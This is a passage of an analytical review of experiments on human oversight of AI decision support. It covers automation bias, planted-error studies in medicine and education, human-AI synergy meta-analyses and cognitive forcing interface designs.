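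Confident mistakes are the weak point, because no one reviews them. Reviewing every case might not catch many of them either. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50 percent chance. A malfunction is more dangerous, since it can make the AI's confidence estimates wrong. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate these estimates as conditions slowly change, but this requires cases with known answers. A clinic that automates some cases should therefore still have people check a random sample of them.

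### Comparing a reviewer with an ideal one

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate if a person follows the AI when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. This standard relies on hindsight. If an AI is right 95 percent of the time on a certain kind of scan and the radiologist has no reason to doubt its answer, following that answer is sensible even if it turns out to be wrong.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. They look only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and define her reliance level as the share of those cases in which she adopts the AI's answer.

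Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an AI on 100 scans. On the 50 sharp ones, the AI is right in 45 cases and the radiologist in 5. On the 50 blurred ones, the AI is right in 15 and the radiologist in 35. Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers, and never following it gives 40. The ideal radiologist follows the AI on sharp scans and her own judgment on blurred ones, and gets 80 right.

Suppose Ana follows the AI on half of the scans, chosen at random. Her reliance level matches the ideal one, but she gets only about 50 right. Guo and colleagues call her shortfall of 30 a discrimination loss, because she follows the AI on the wrong cases. She needs help telling the scans apart. Ben follows the AI on all the sharp scans and 20 of the blurred ones, and gets about 72 right. His shortfall of only 8 is a reliance loss, which he can fix by following the AI less often.

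When Guo and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments in this way, some of the conclusions changed. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from adding human judgement, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. In another, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as good as they were. They relied on it too much, as the original researchers had suspected, but this did little harm. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

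The method works only if researchers have the correct answers and each person's answer from before she saw the advice. The main analysis estimated the ideal from the same data used to score people, which can set the ideal higher than anyone could reach. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

### Why an agreement rate cannot show whether review works

The easiest figure for an organisation to collect is how often its reviewers agree with the AI, but the same agreement rate can accompany very different numbers of errors. Suppose the AI errs in 5 percent of 10,000 cases and reviewers agree with it in 95 percent. If they overrode exactly the 500 wrong recommendations, no errors remain. If they overrode 500 cases at random, they corrected about 25 errors and made about 475 new ones, for a total of about 950.

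*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which eight reported agreement rates and eight reported how often people switched to the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Agreement also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the AI.

Two other measures are more informative. Ten of the studies measured how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice, and nine measured how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the advice was wrong. An organisation can calculate these only if reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's.

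The EDPS counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes. To show such an effect, an organisation has to find out the right answer in some of the cases where the reviewer accepted the recommendation, as well as in the overrides. This can take a lot of work. In the example where the AI errs in 1 percent of cases, the reviewer accepts 9,752 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An auditor who rechecked 1,000 accepted cases at random would find about five errors.

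## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

The examples in the previous section assumed that a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors. Researchers measure the true share by planting wrong advice in cases whose answers they know and counting how often people follow it.

### A system that gets worse

In the heart-sound study, Schlicker and colleagues made the software less reliable in steps, until every recommendation in the last ten cases was wrong. Half of the 48 physicians had to enter their own diagnosis before they saw the recommendation. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes reviewers think before they accept advice. The researchers expected this group to catch more errors than the group that saw the recommendation first. But physicians who judged first caught 52 percent of the errors in the last ten cases, compared with 65 percent in the other group. The groups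 were small and individuals differed widely, so the gap could be due to chance. It is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for this task.

The accuracy of these physicians' first answers did not fall significantly over the 40 cases, but their final answers got worse. In the last ten cases, the software disagreed with every correct first answer, and the group lost accuracy by deferring to it. Inattention is a poor explanation, because the physicians had already listened to the recording and made a diagnosis.

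The physicians also rated their confidence in each diagnosis and their trust in the software on five-point scales. Their confidence in their first answers fell, although those answers were about as accurate as before. This drop was clear by the third set of cases, while the drop in trust in the software was clear only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians questioned their own judgement before they questioned the software.

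The physicians had some reason to defer to the software, because the researchers had told them it was 96 percent accurate in validation. Suppose a physician is right 75 percent of the time and her errors are unrelated to the software's. If the 96 percent figure is true, the software is right in eight of every nine disagreements. Deferring is then sensible unless the software malfunctions and the figure no longer holds. A hospital that tells its staff how well a system did in validation may therefore make a later malfunction harder to notice.

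Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible criteria for successful oversight: the physician and the software together should do better than the software alone, or they should do no worse than a physician without it. In the first ten cases, the physicians failed the first criterion because they were less accurate than the software. In the other thirty, they met the first but failed the second. The first criterion gets easier to meet as the software gets worse, and if every recommendation is wrong, a physician meets it by being right once. It is useful for deciding whether a working system needs a reviewer, but the second criterion is the one that protects patients during a malfunction.

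### Training and experience

Physicians might catch more of an AI's errors if they had learned how AI goes wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references.

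Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

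Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases they affected.

The course did not fully protect the physicians from faulty advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect help that the first group received and the second did not. Its results therefore do not show whether physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

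Clinical experience seems to offer partial protection. In the 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists by almost half, and reduced that of inexperienced radiologists even more.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that misleading AI estimates affected junior radiology residents much more than senior ones. They gave 20 residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Every case had one version with a sensible estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77 percent of cases with a sensible estimate and 45 percent with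 a misleading one. In cancer cases, their share of correct choices fell from 92 to 48 percent. Residents in their fourth and fifth years chose correctly in 91 percent of all cases with a sensible estimate and 89 percent with a misleading one.

Dratsch's radiologists read mammograms, whereas these residents read written descriptions of what a scan showed. A report of a suspicious mass clearly contradicts a low risk estimate, but a faint shadow on an image may not. The misleading estimates also differed from the sensible ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. The advanced residents evidently noticed, because their median confidence in the estimates dropped from five out of five to one, while that of early-stage residents dropped only from four to three. However, each group had only ten residents, and experience made no difference to the results in the heart-sound experiment. Seniority probably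 helps most when the evidence the reviewer sees plainly conflicts with the advice.

### "Cognitive surrender" to a chatbot

In these medical experiments, people may follow wrong advice because the case is difficult. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used short puzzles that most adults can check. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

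Shaw and Nave's preprint covers three experiments with 1,372 people, each of whom tried seven puzzles. People could use or ignore a GPT-4o chatbot shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave call the result "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

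In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of them. Those with access solved 71.0 percent when the chatbot was set to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 80 percent of the time.

That last figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of themselves. People without the chatbot got most of the puzzles wrong, and someone who typed in its wrong answer may have believed it already. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm, but it also includes puzzles for which people left the chatbot closed. If the chatbot made no difference on those puzzles, its wrong advice lowered accuracy by about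 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people asked for it.

The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with it still solved about 51 percent of the puzzles on average, five points more than people without it. Their confidence rose from 65 to 77 on a scale of 100, a larger increase than in their accuracy.

The experiment showed that wrong answers from a chatbot change what people answer. "Surrender" is an interpretation of why, because accuracy, chatbot use and confidence do not measure how much people were thinking. Someone who weighed the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would produce the same data as someone who copied the answer without reading further.

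In another experiment, Shaw and Nave rewarded some people for each right answer with 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. When the chatbot was wrong, these people rejected its answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people who got neither rewards nor feedback. When the chatbot was right, they followed its answer 92 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent. They were thus better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment combined rewards and feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped.

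### The effect of the AI label

People also accept wrong answers from colleagues. To find out whether people treat an AI's mistakes differently, researchers have to keep the mistake the same and change only its supposed source.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes such an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10, which they could change. A list marked each of the pupil's five answers as correct or incorrect. In one version, four answers were correct, so the pupil deserved 8 points and the score was too harsh. In another, the score was too lenient. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and the other half read that an AI had.

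The main outcome is how far off a score remains after a teacher revises it, which Goulas and colleagues call the grading fairness gap. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that for harsh scores, the gap was 22 percent larger when the score had an AI label. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh score one point too low on average, they would leave the AI's about 1.2 points too low. For lenient scores, the label made no statistically significant difference.

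The teachers could work out the fair score by counting the correct answers, so some apparent failures to notice mistakes may be reluctance to correct them. The AI label made teachers less likely to correct unfairly low scores, but not overly generous ones, and it is unclear why. A teacher who saw only one exercise could not learn how reliable the supposed AI was, and might have corrected it more readily after seeing it make several such mistakes.

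### Advice that discriminates

In the largest of these experiments, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks. In one, people added up numbers for five minutes, which represented job performance. In the other, they received money from a lender and chose how much to pay back, which represented repaying a loan.

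The researchers used the results to build two programs that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The "fair" version left both out. The 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. They also warned users of the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

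The professionals favoured Germans both with and without AI. They favoured women without AI, men with the generic software, and neither gender with the fair software. The warning evidently did not deter people from using the generic version.

However, the professionals did not follow either version of the software closely. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias.

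The professionals overrode the fair version partly to suit their own preferences, which influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. They rejected a lot of advice, but not specifically the unfair advice. A company's reviewers could therefore override its software often and still pass on the software's bias.

Unfair advice is also harder to recognise as a mistake than a wrong diagnosis. In the researchers' tests, the generic software, which discriminated by gender, predicted performance with about 92 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for the fair version. A recruiter who looked only for bad predictions would therefore have had less reason to object to the generic software. She had to decide that gender should not count even if it helped to predict performance. In follow-up interviews, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

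The experiment is strong evidence that discriminatory advice can make human decisions less fair to women. It is weaker evidence against keeping a person in the process, since the alternative might be to let the software decide alone. The professionals followed the generic software only loosely, so their choices probably favoured men less than its grades did.

### People also reject good advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. People in the fact-checking experiment from the previous section also gave the AI's advice too little weight.

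These findings can be consistent with the planted-error experiments. For example, a radiologist might follow the AI in 70 percent of disagreements, whatever the scan looks like. She would seem gullible in an experiment that gave her only wrong advice, because she would follow 70 percent of it, and stubborn in one that gave her only right advice, because she would reject 30 percent. Her behaviour would be the same in both experiments, and her problem would be that she can't tell which advice is wrong. The physicians in the heart-sound study followed some wrong advice and rejected some right advice in the same session.

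An experiment that includes only wrong advice from the AI will reveal any overreliance, but it will miss any tendency to reject correct advice. This is a reason to distrust general recommendations, based on such a result, that reviewers be more sceptical or more trusting.

### How the experiments differ from real work

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes findings from simulated reading experiments as a "signal", meaning they suggest hypotheses but do not settle them. One reason for caution is how often the AI's advice was wrong in these experiments.

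| Experiment | Wrong advice | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 20 of 40 cases | First answers without advice, from half of the physicians |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Other physicians with unaltered advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 cases | Correct advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About half of the cases | Correct advice |
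| Shaw and Nave | About half of the puzzles | People without the chatbot |

Frequent errors in these experiments exaggerate the total damage from wrong advice. If Qazi's physicians lost 28 points on each case with faulty advice, but only 2 percent of cases had it, their average score would fall by about half a point instead of 14. But frequent errors probably also make reviewers look better at catching each one, because people who see several strange recommendations in an hour have reason to become suspicious. A radiologist who has agreed with the software for a month may have stopped checking its advice, and none of these experiments lasted long enough for that habit to form.

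The three medical experiments without an unaided group probably overstate the harm done by bad advice. They compare accuracy after bad advice with accuracy after good advice, which is often higher than the accuracy of people working alone.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Schlicker and colleagues chose recordings of similar difficulty for each set of cases. Real software is more likely to fail on a noisy recording, which a physician would also find difficult, so the experiment may have made errors easier to catch than they would be in a clinic. The puzzle experiments probably made errors harder to catch than real ones, because the chatbot always made the mistake that people find most tempting.

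Low stakes probably make people seem more careless than they are at work. The Greek teachers could not harm a real pupil, and their only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity for each completed survey. Rewards and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, so a physician who is responsible for a patient might also check more carefully. But unlike the people in that experiment, she would rarely learn within seconds whether she was right. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they received no such feedback on their decisions.

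Isolating the task can bias the result either way. The physicians with the headphones could not examine the patient, ask about symptoms or look up vital signs, any of which might have exposed a wrong recommendation. They also had a quiet room, a break halfway through and no other patients waiting. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder in practice.

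Shaw and Nave tested time pressure by giving some people 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice fell from 20 to 12 percent. But accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot also fell, from 47 to 33 percent, and they found no reliable evidence that hurried people were worse at choosing which of the chatbot's answers to follow. The time limit seems to have made the puzzles harder without making people more likely to believe wrong advice.

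## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Experiments that plant errors in an AI's advice show how people respond when the advice is wrong. An organisation deciding whether to use a human reviewer also needs to know how well the reviewer and the AI perform together when good and bad advice come in their usual proportions. Researchers test this by giving similar cases to people alone, to the AI alone and to people with the AI's help.

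### Why the AI needs a group of its own

Augmentation is the right test for a hospital that must have a doctor sign every diagnosis and is deciding whether to buy diagnostic software. A bank that could let its software approve small loans by itself needs the stricter test of synergy, because if the software is more accurate alone than with a reviewer, accuracy is no reason to pay for one.

An experiment without an AI-only group cannot answer the bank's question. Suppose people get 70 percent of cases right alone and 80 percent with the AI. Adding people improves the result if the AI alone gets 75 percent right, but worsens it if the AI alone gets 90 percent right. Most researchers leave this group out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons between unaided people and people using generative AI, and only 171 of them included a result for the AI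 alone.

### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the findings mostly concern decision support.

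The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. If people's test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10, people with AI would score about 6 points higher than people alone and 2 points lower than the better of the two.

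Chance may explain part of the shortfall when people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. If people and AI are about equally good, chance decides which one scores higher in a given experiment, so the higher score is slightly inflated. This effect could not easily explain larger shortfalls.

The results also varied widely. Most came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, where people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). In the 34 results from tasks such as writing or making images, the two together did slightly better (0.19), but the confidence interval included zero.

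The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI, and almost all of its experiments are different. Its averages are similar: 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of the two. Without the experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers, the second average is −0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits over people alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

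### Who is better to begin with

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People had to spot fake hotel reviews in one task and classify pictures of birds in another.

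| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Change from people alone | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI alone would have been better for removing fake reviews from a website, but a study that reported only augmentation would make the hotel reviews look like the greater success.

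A rough calculation shows that people used the AI's advice better with the birds than with the hotel reviews. It assumes that people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's and that people never abandoned a right answer when the AI agreed with it. On those assumptions, people disagreed with the AI on 48 percent of the hotel reviews, and the AI was right in about seven out of ten of those disagreements. Since people were right on 69 percent of reviews overall, they must have ended up with the right answer in only six out of ten disagreements, so they would have done better by always following the AI. With the birds, people would have been right in 61 percent of disagreements if they had always kept their own answer, but they ended up right in about 86 percent.

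Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has mistaken a shadow for a marking, but a person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer, and sometimes rejects it anyway. This explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers did not test it. Also, no one randomly assigned a strong or weak AI to each experiment, so tasks on which people do better may differ in other ways that also make advice easier to use.

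### Did people have a chance to learn?

A reviewer learns when to trust a system partly by finding out when it was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only 10 in which at least some conditions gave participants the correct answer after each case. Participants typically had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand.

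Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its recommendations. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* of −0.31, with a 95 percent credible interval of −0.48 to −0.11). With both, they did better (0.30), but this estimate rests on only 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Explanations may persuade people whether or not the AI is right, and feedback would let them learn which ones to believe. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, which did not separate experiments with feedback from those without.

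These findings are correlational. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may also have had easier tasks or more useful AI. The direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the experiments one at a time, but this cannot rule out every other explanation.

Even if feedback helps, it may not produce synergy. In three studies with data on individual cases, people learned over time to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals. Someone who learns to copy a better AI can match its performance, but to exceed it they must also learn which cases the AI gets wrong.

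Many workplaces resemble the experiments that gave participants no feedback. A recruiter rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done, and a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer. The pooled average may therefore be a fair guide to how well people do with AI in such jobs, even if it underestimates how well they could do.

### Did people have enough information?

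Another objection is that many experiments fault people for missing an answer they had no way of finding. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 had at least one condition that gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, even in principle.

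In one of their invented examples, people book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. The researchers tell them that the AI is right 80 percent of the time but not how often flights are late. Suppose the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights. If half of all flights are late, a flight that the AI marks as delayed has an 80 percent chance of being late. If only one in ten is late, the chance is 31 percent. Ignoring the warning could be careless in the first case and sensible in the second, but the participants cannot tell which case they are in.

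Participants also need to know how the researchers will score them. In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers scored answers by a different rule from the one that set participants' pay.

The objection affects how to interpret the averages more than the averages themselves. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show whether access to an AI changed accuracy, even if participants lacked information. But in that case researchers cannot conclude that participants reasoned badly. If the hotel-review participants did worse than the AI, the AI was the better choice for that task as the researchers set it up, whatever the reason. But a company that wants to improve its reviewers' work should check whether they know how often the AI is wrong and which mistakes matter most before it concludes that they are biased.

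### Physicians with GPT-4

The best-known example of people failing to benefit from a strong AI comes from medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal references, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

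Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent. After adjustment, the difference between physicians with and without GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8. Sánchez notes that this interval rules out a large benefit from giving physicians GPT-4 but not a modest one.

The headline figures make the AI's lead look more certain than it is. The AI-only result comes from three runs on the same six cases, and the confidence interval for its advantage over physicians without GPT-4 runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used such a chatbot at most once. Graders gave points for each piece of evidence, so a physician short of time could lose points for things she knew but did not write down. Goh and colleagues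 suggested that better prompting might have helped the physicians, but did not test this.

A similar trial of treatment decisions had a more encouraging result. In the trial, described in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, researchers at Stanford and two other institutions gave 92 physicians five cases with open-ended questions and no single right answer. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may account for some of the gain. But Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) report in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* that physicians with GPT-4 still did no better than GPT-4 alone.

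Their own study shows how impressive augmentation can look when the AI is not also tested alone. Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient describing chest pain, answered four questions, consulted GPT-4 and then could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent when the patient was a white man and from 63 to 80 percent when the patient was a Black woman. No group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so part of the gain may have come from a second look. GPT-4 also received a written description of a subtle heart-tracing abnormality that the physicians had to spot for themselves.

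### A simulated clinic

In a real consultation, physicians have to decide what to ask, rather than getting all the relevant facts as they do in a written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied 13 Spanish family doctors, who each held 20 spoken consultations with software that played the patient. In randomly selected consultations, a system built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses at the end of each consultation.

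The doctors included the correct diagnosis in 62.3 percent of consultations without the AI and 74.6 percent with it, a difference of 12.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The improvement in their first-choice diagnosis was smaller and could have been due to chance. Doctors without the AI could not look anything up, although they could have done so in a real clinic, and the physicians in Goh's trials were free to. This probably made the AI's contribution look larger. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system.

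The system also produced diagnoses in the background when the doctors could not see them, so the researchers could compare doctors alone, doctors with the AI, and the AI alone. They found no significant difference between doctors with the AI and the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable advantage for either. Even the AI alone depended on the doctor, because it worked from the patient's answers to questions the doctor had chosen. A poor interview would therefore have hurt its score as well.

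When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first choice was the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could see its answer and in 19 of the 47 where they could not. The difference may be due to chance, and even if it is real, many of the matching errors would have happened even if the doctors had not seen the AI's answer. The same symptoms often misled both doctor and AI, and combining the two is unlikely to correct errors that each makes independently.

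### Fairness in a recruitment agency

Synergy can also be measured by fairness. In the Jobindex study, Kaya and Bogers compared how often recruiters and the software selected women and men from the database, and found that the combination produced the fairest lists. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a lower ratio means that women were selected less often. The ratio was 0.699 for the software's top recommendations, 0.813 for candidates contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations, and 0.854 for candidates contacted by recruiters who looked at the recommendations first.

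However, recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The software's own lists had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters looked at the recommendations and 0.699 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. Much of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 could therefore be due to the kind of vacancy rather than to working with the software.

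The comparison within the same vacancies is more informative. Where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the ratio was 0.710 for the software's top choices, 0.791 for the candidates recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.876 for those they then found through their own searches. Recruiters made the software's selection more balanced, and their own searches were more balanced still. It is unclear why, since they could not see candidates' gender.

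The ratio compares women and men across the whole database, including people unqualified for a given job. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated every qualified applicant equally. The results are therefore better evidence of whom recruiters contacted than of whether they treated candidates fairly.

### What stronger AI might change

Most of these experiments used AI that is now several years old. If the split by relative strength still holds, better AI should make synergy rarer, because the AI will be the stronger partner in more tasks. Suppose a new model classifies 95 percent of the bird pictures correctly. The same people, at 81 percent, would be the weaker partner, and the 2024 pattern suggests that they would do better with the AI than alone but worse than the AI alone. The AI would improve their work more than before, but accuracy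 would no longer be a reason for their employer to keep them in the loop.

This is an inference, and the newer evidence does not settle it. The shortfall against the better performer was larger in the 2026 analysis than in the 2024 one (−0.35 compared with −0.23), but the confidence intervals overlap. Vaccaro and colleagues report that generative AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were, but do not report how the shortfall varied with relative performance. Agarwal and colleagues predict that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, people who check every statement would do worse than the model alone. This is consistent with the inference but is also an extrapolation.

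The pattern also comes almost entirely from experiments in which the AI recommends and a person decides every case. A model that is better overall may still be worse at part of the job, such as interviewing a nervous patient, which an employer could leave to a person. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few for a firm result. The 2026 analysis found that dividing the work was associated with better results relative to both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone, but it presents this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

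## Experiments on interface design, explanations and training

An organisation that wants a person to decide every case can still change what she sees, when she sees it and what training she gets. These changes are meant to help her catch more of the AI's errors. She could also catch more errors just by rejecting the AI's advice more often, so a good test measures how people respond to correct advice as well as wrong advice.

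### Making people think first

People who work with an AI tend to form a general view of how good it is, then follow or ignore its recommendations without examining each one. Cognitive forcing is meant to break this habit. If the interface delays the recommendation, people have to start on the case themselves.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 US adults recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to remove and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour, both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals.

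Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation that compared possible substitutes and listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or enter their own answer first. Another group had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
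|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient and the best substitute, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, although people without AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

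Forcing may have failed to improve overall accuracy because it made people less accurate when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, people with forcing chose the right ingredient in about 67 percent of those cases, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion at once. This gap is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing reduces total errors only when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. Few organisations would knowingly use a system that is wrong this often for important decisions, though a malfunction could cause that many errors.

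Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chooses the interface its staff like most may choose a worse one.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, both halves of the group got much better at choosing the right ingredient, but only the half with a higher need for cognition got significantly better at choosing both the ingredient and the substitute. This is a reason to check who benefits from a forcing design, but not strong evidence that it fails to help some people.

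### Why forcing did not help the physicians

In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who made their own judgment before seeing the recommendation caught no more errors than those who saw the recommendation first. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this.

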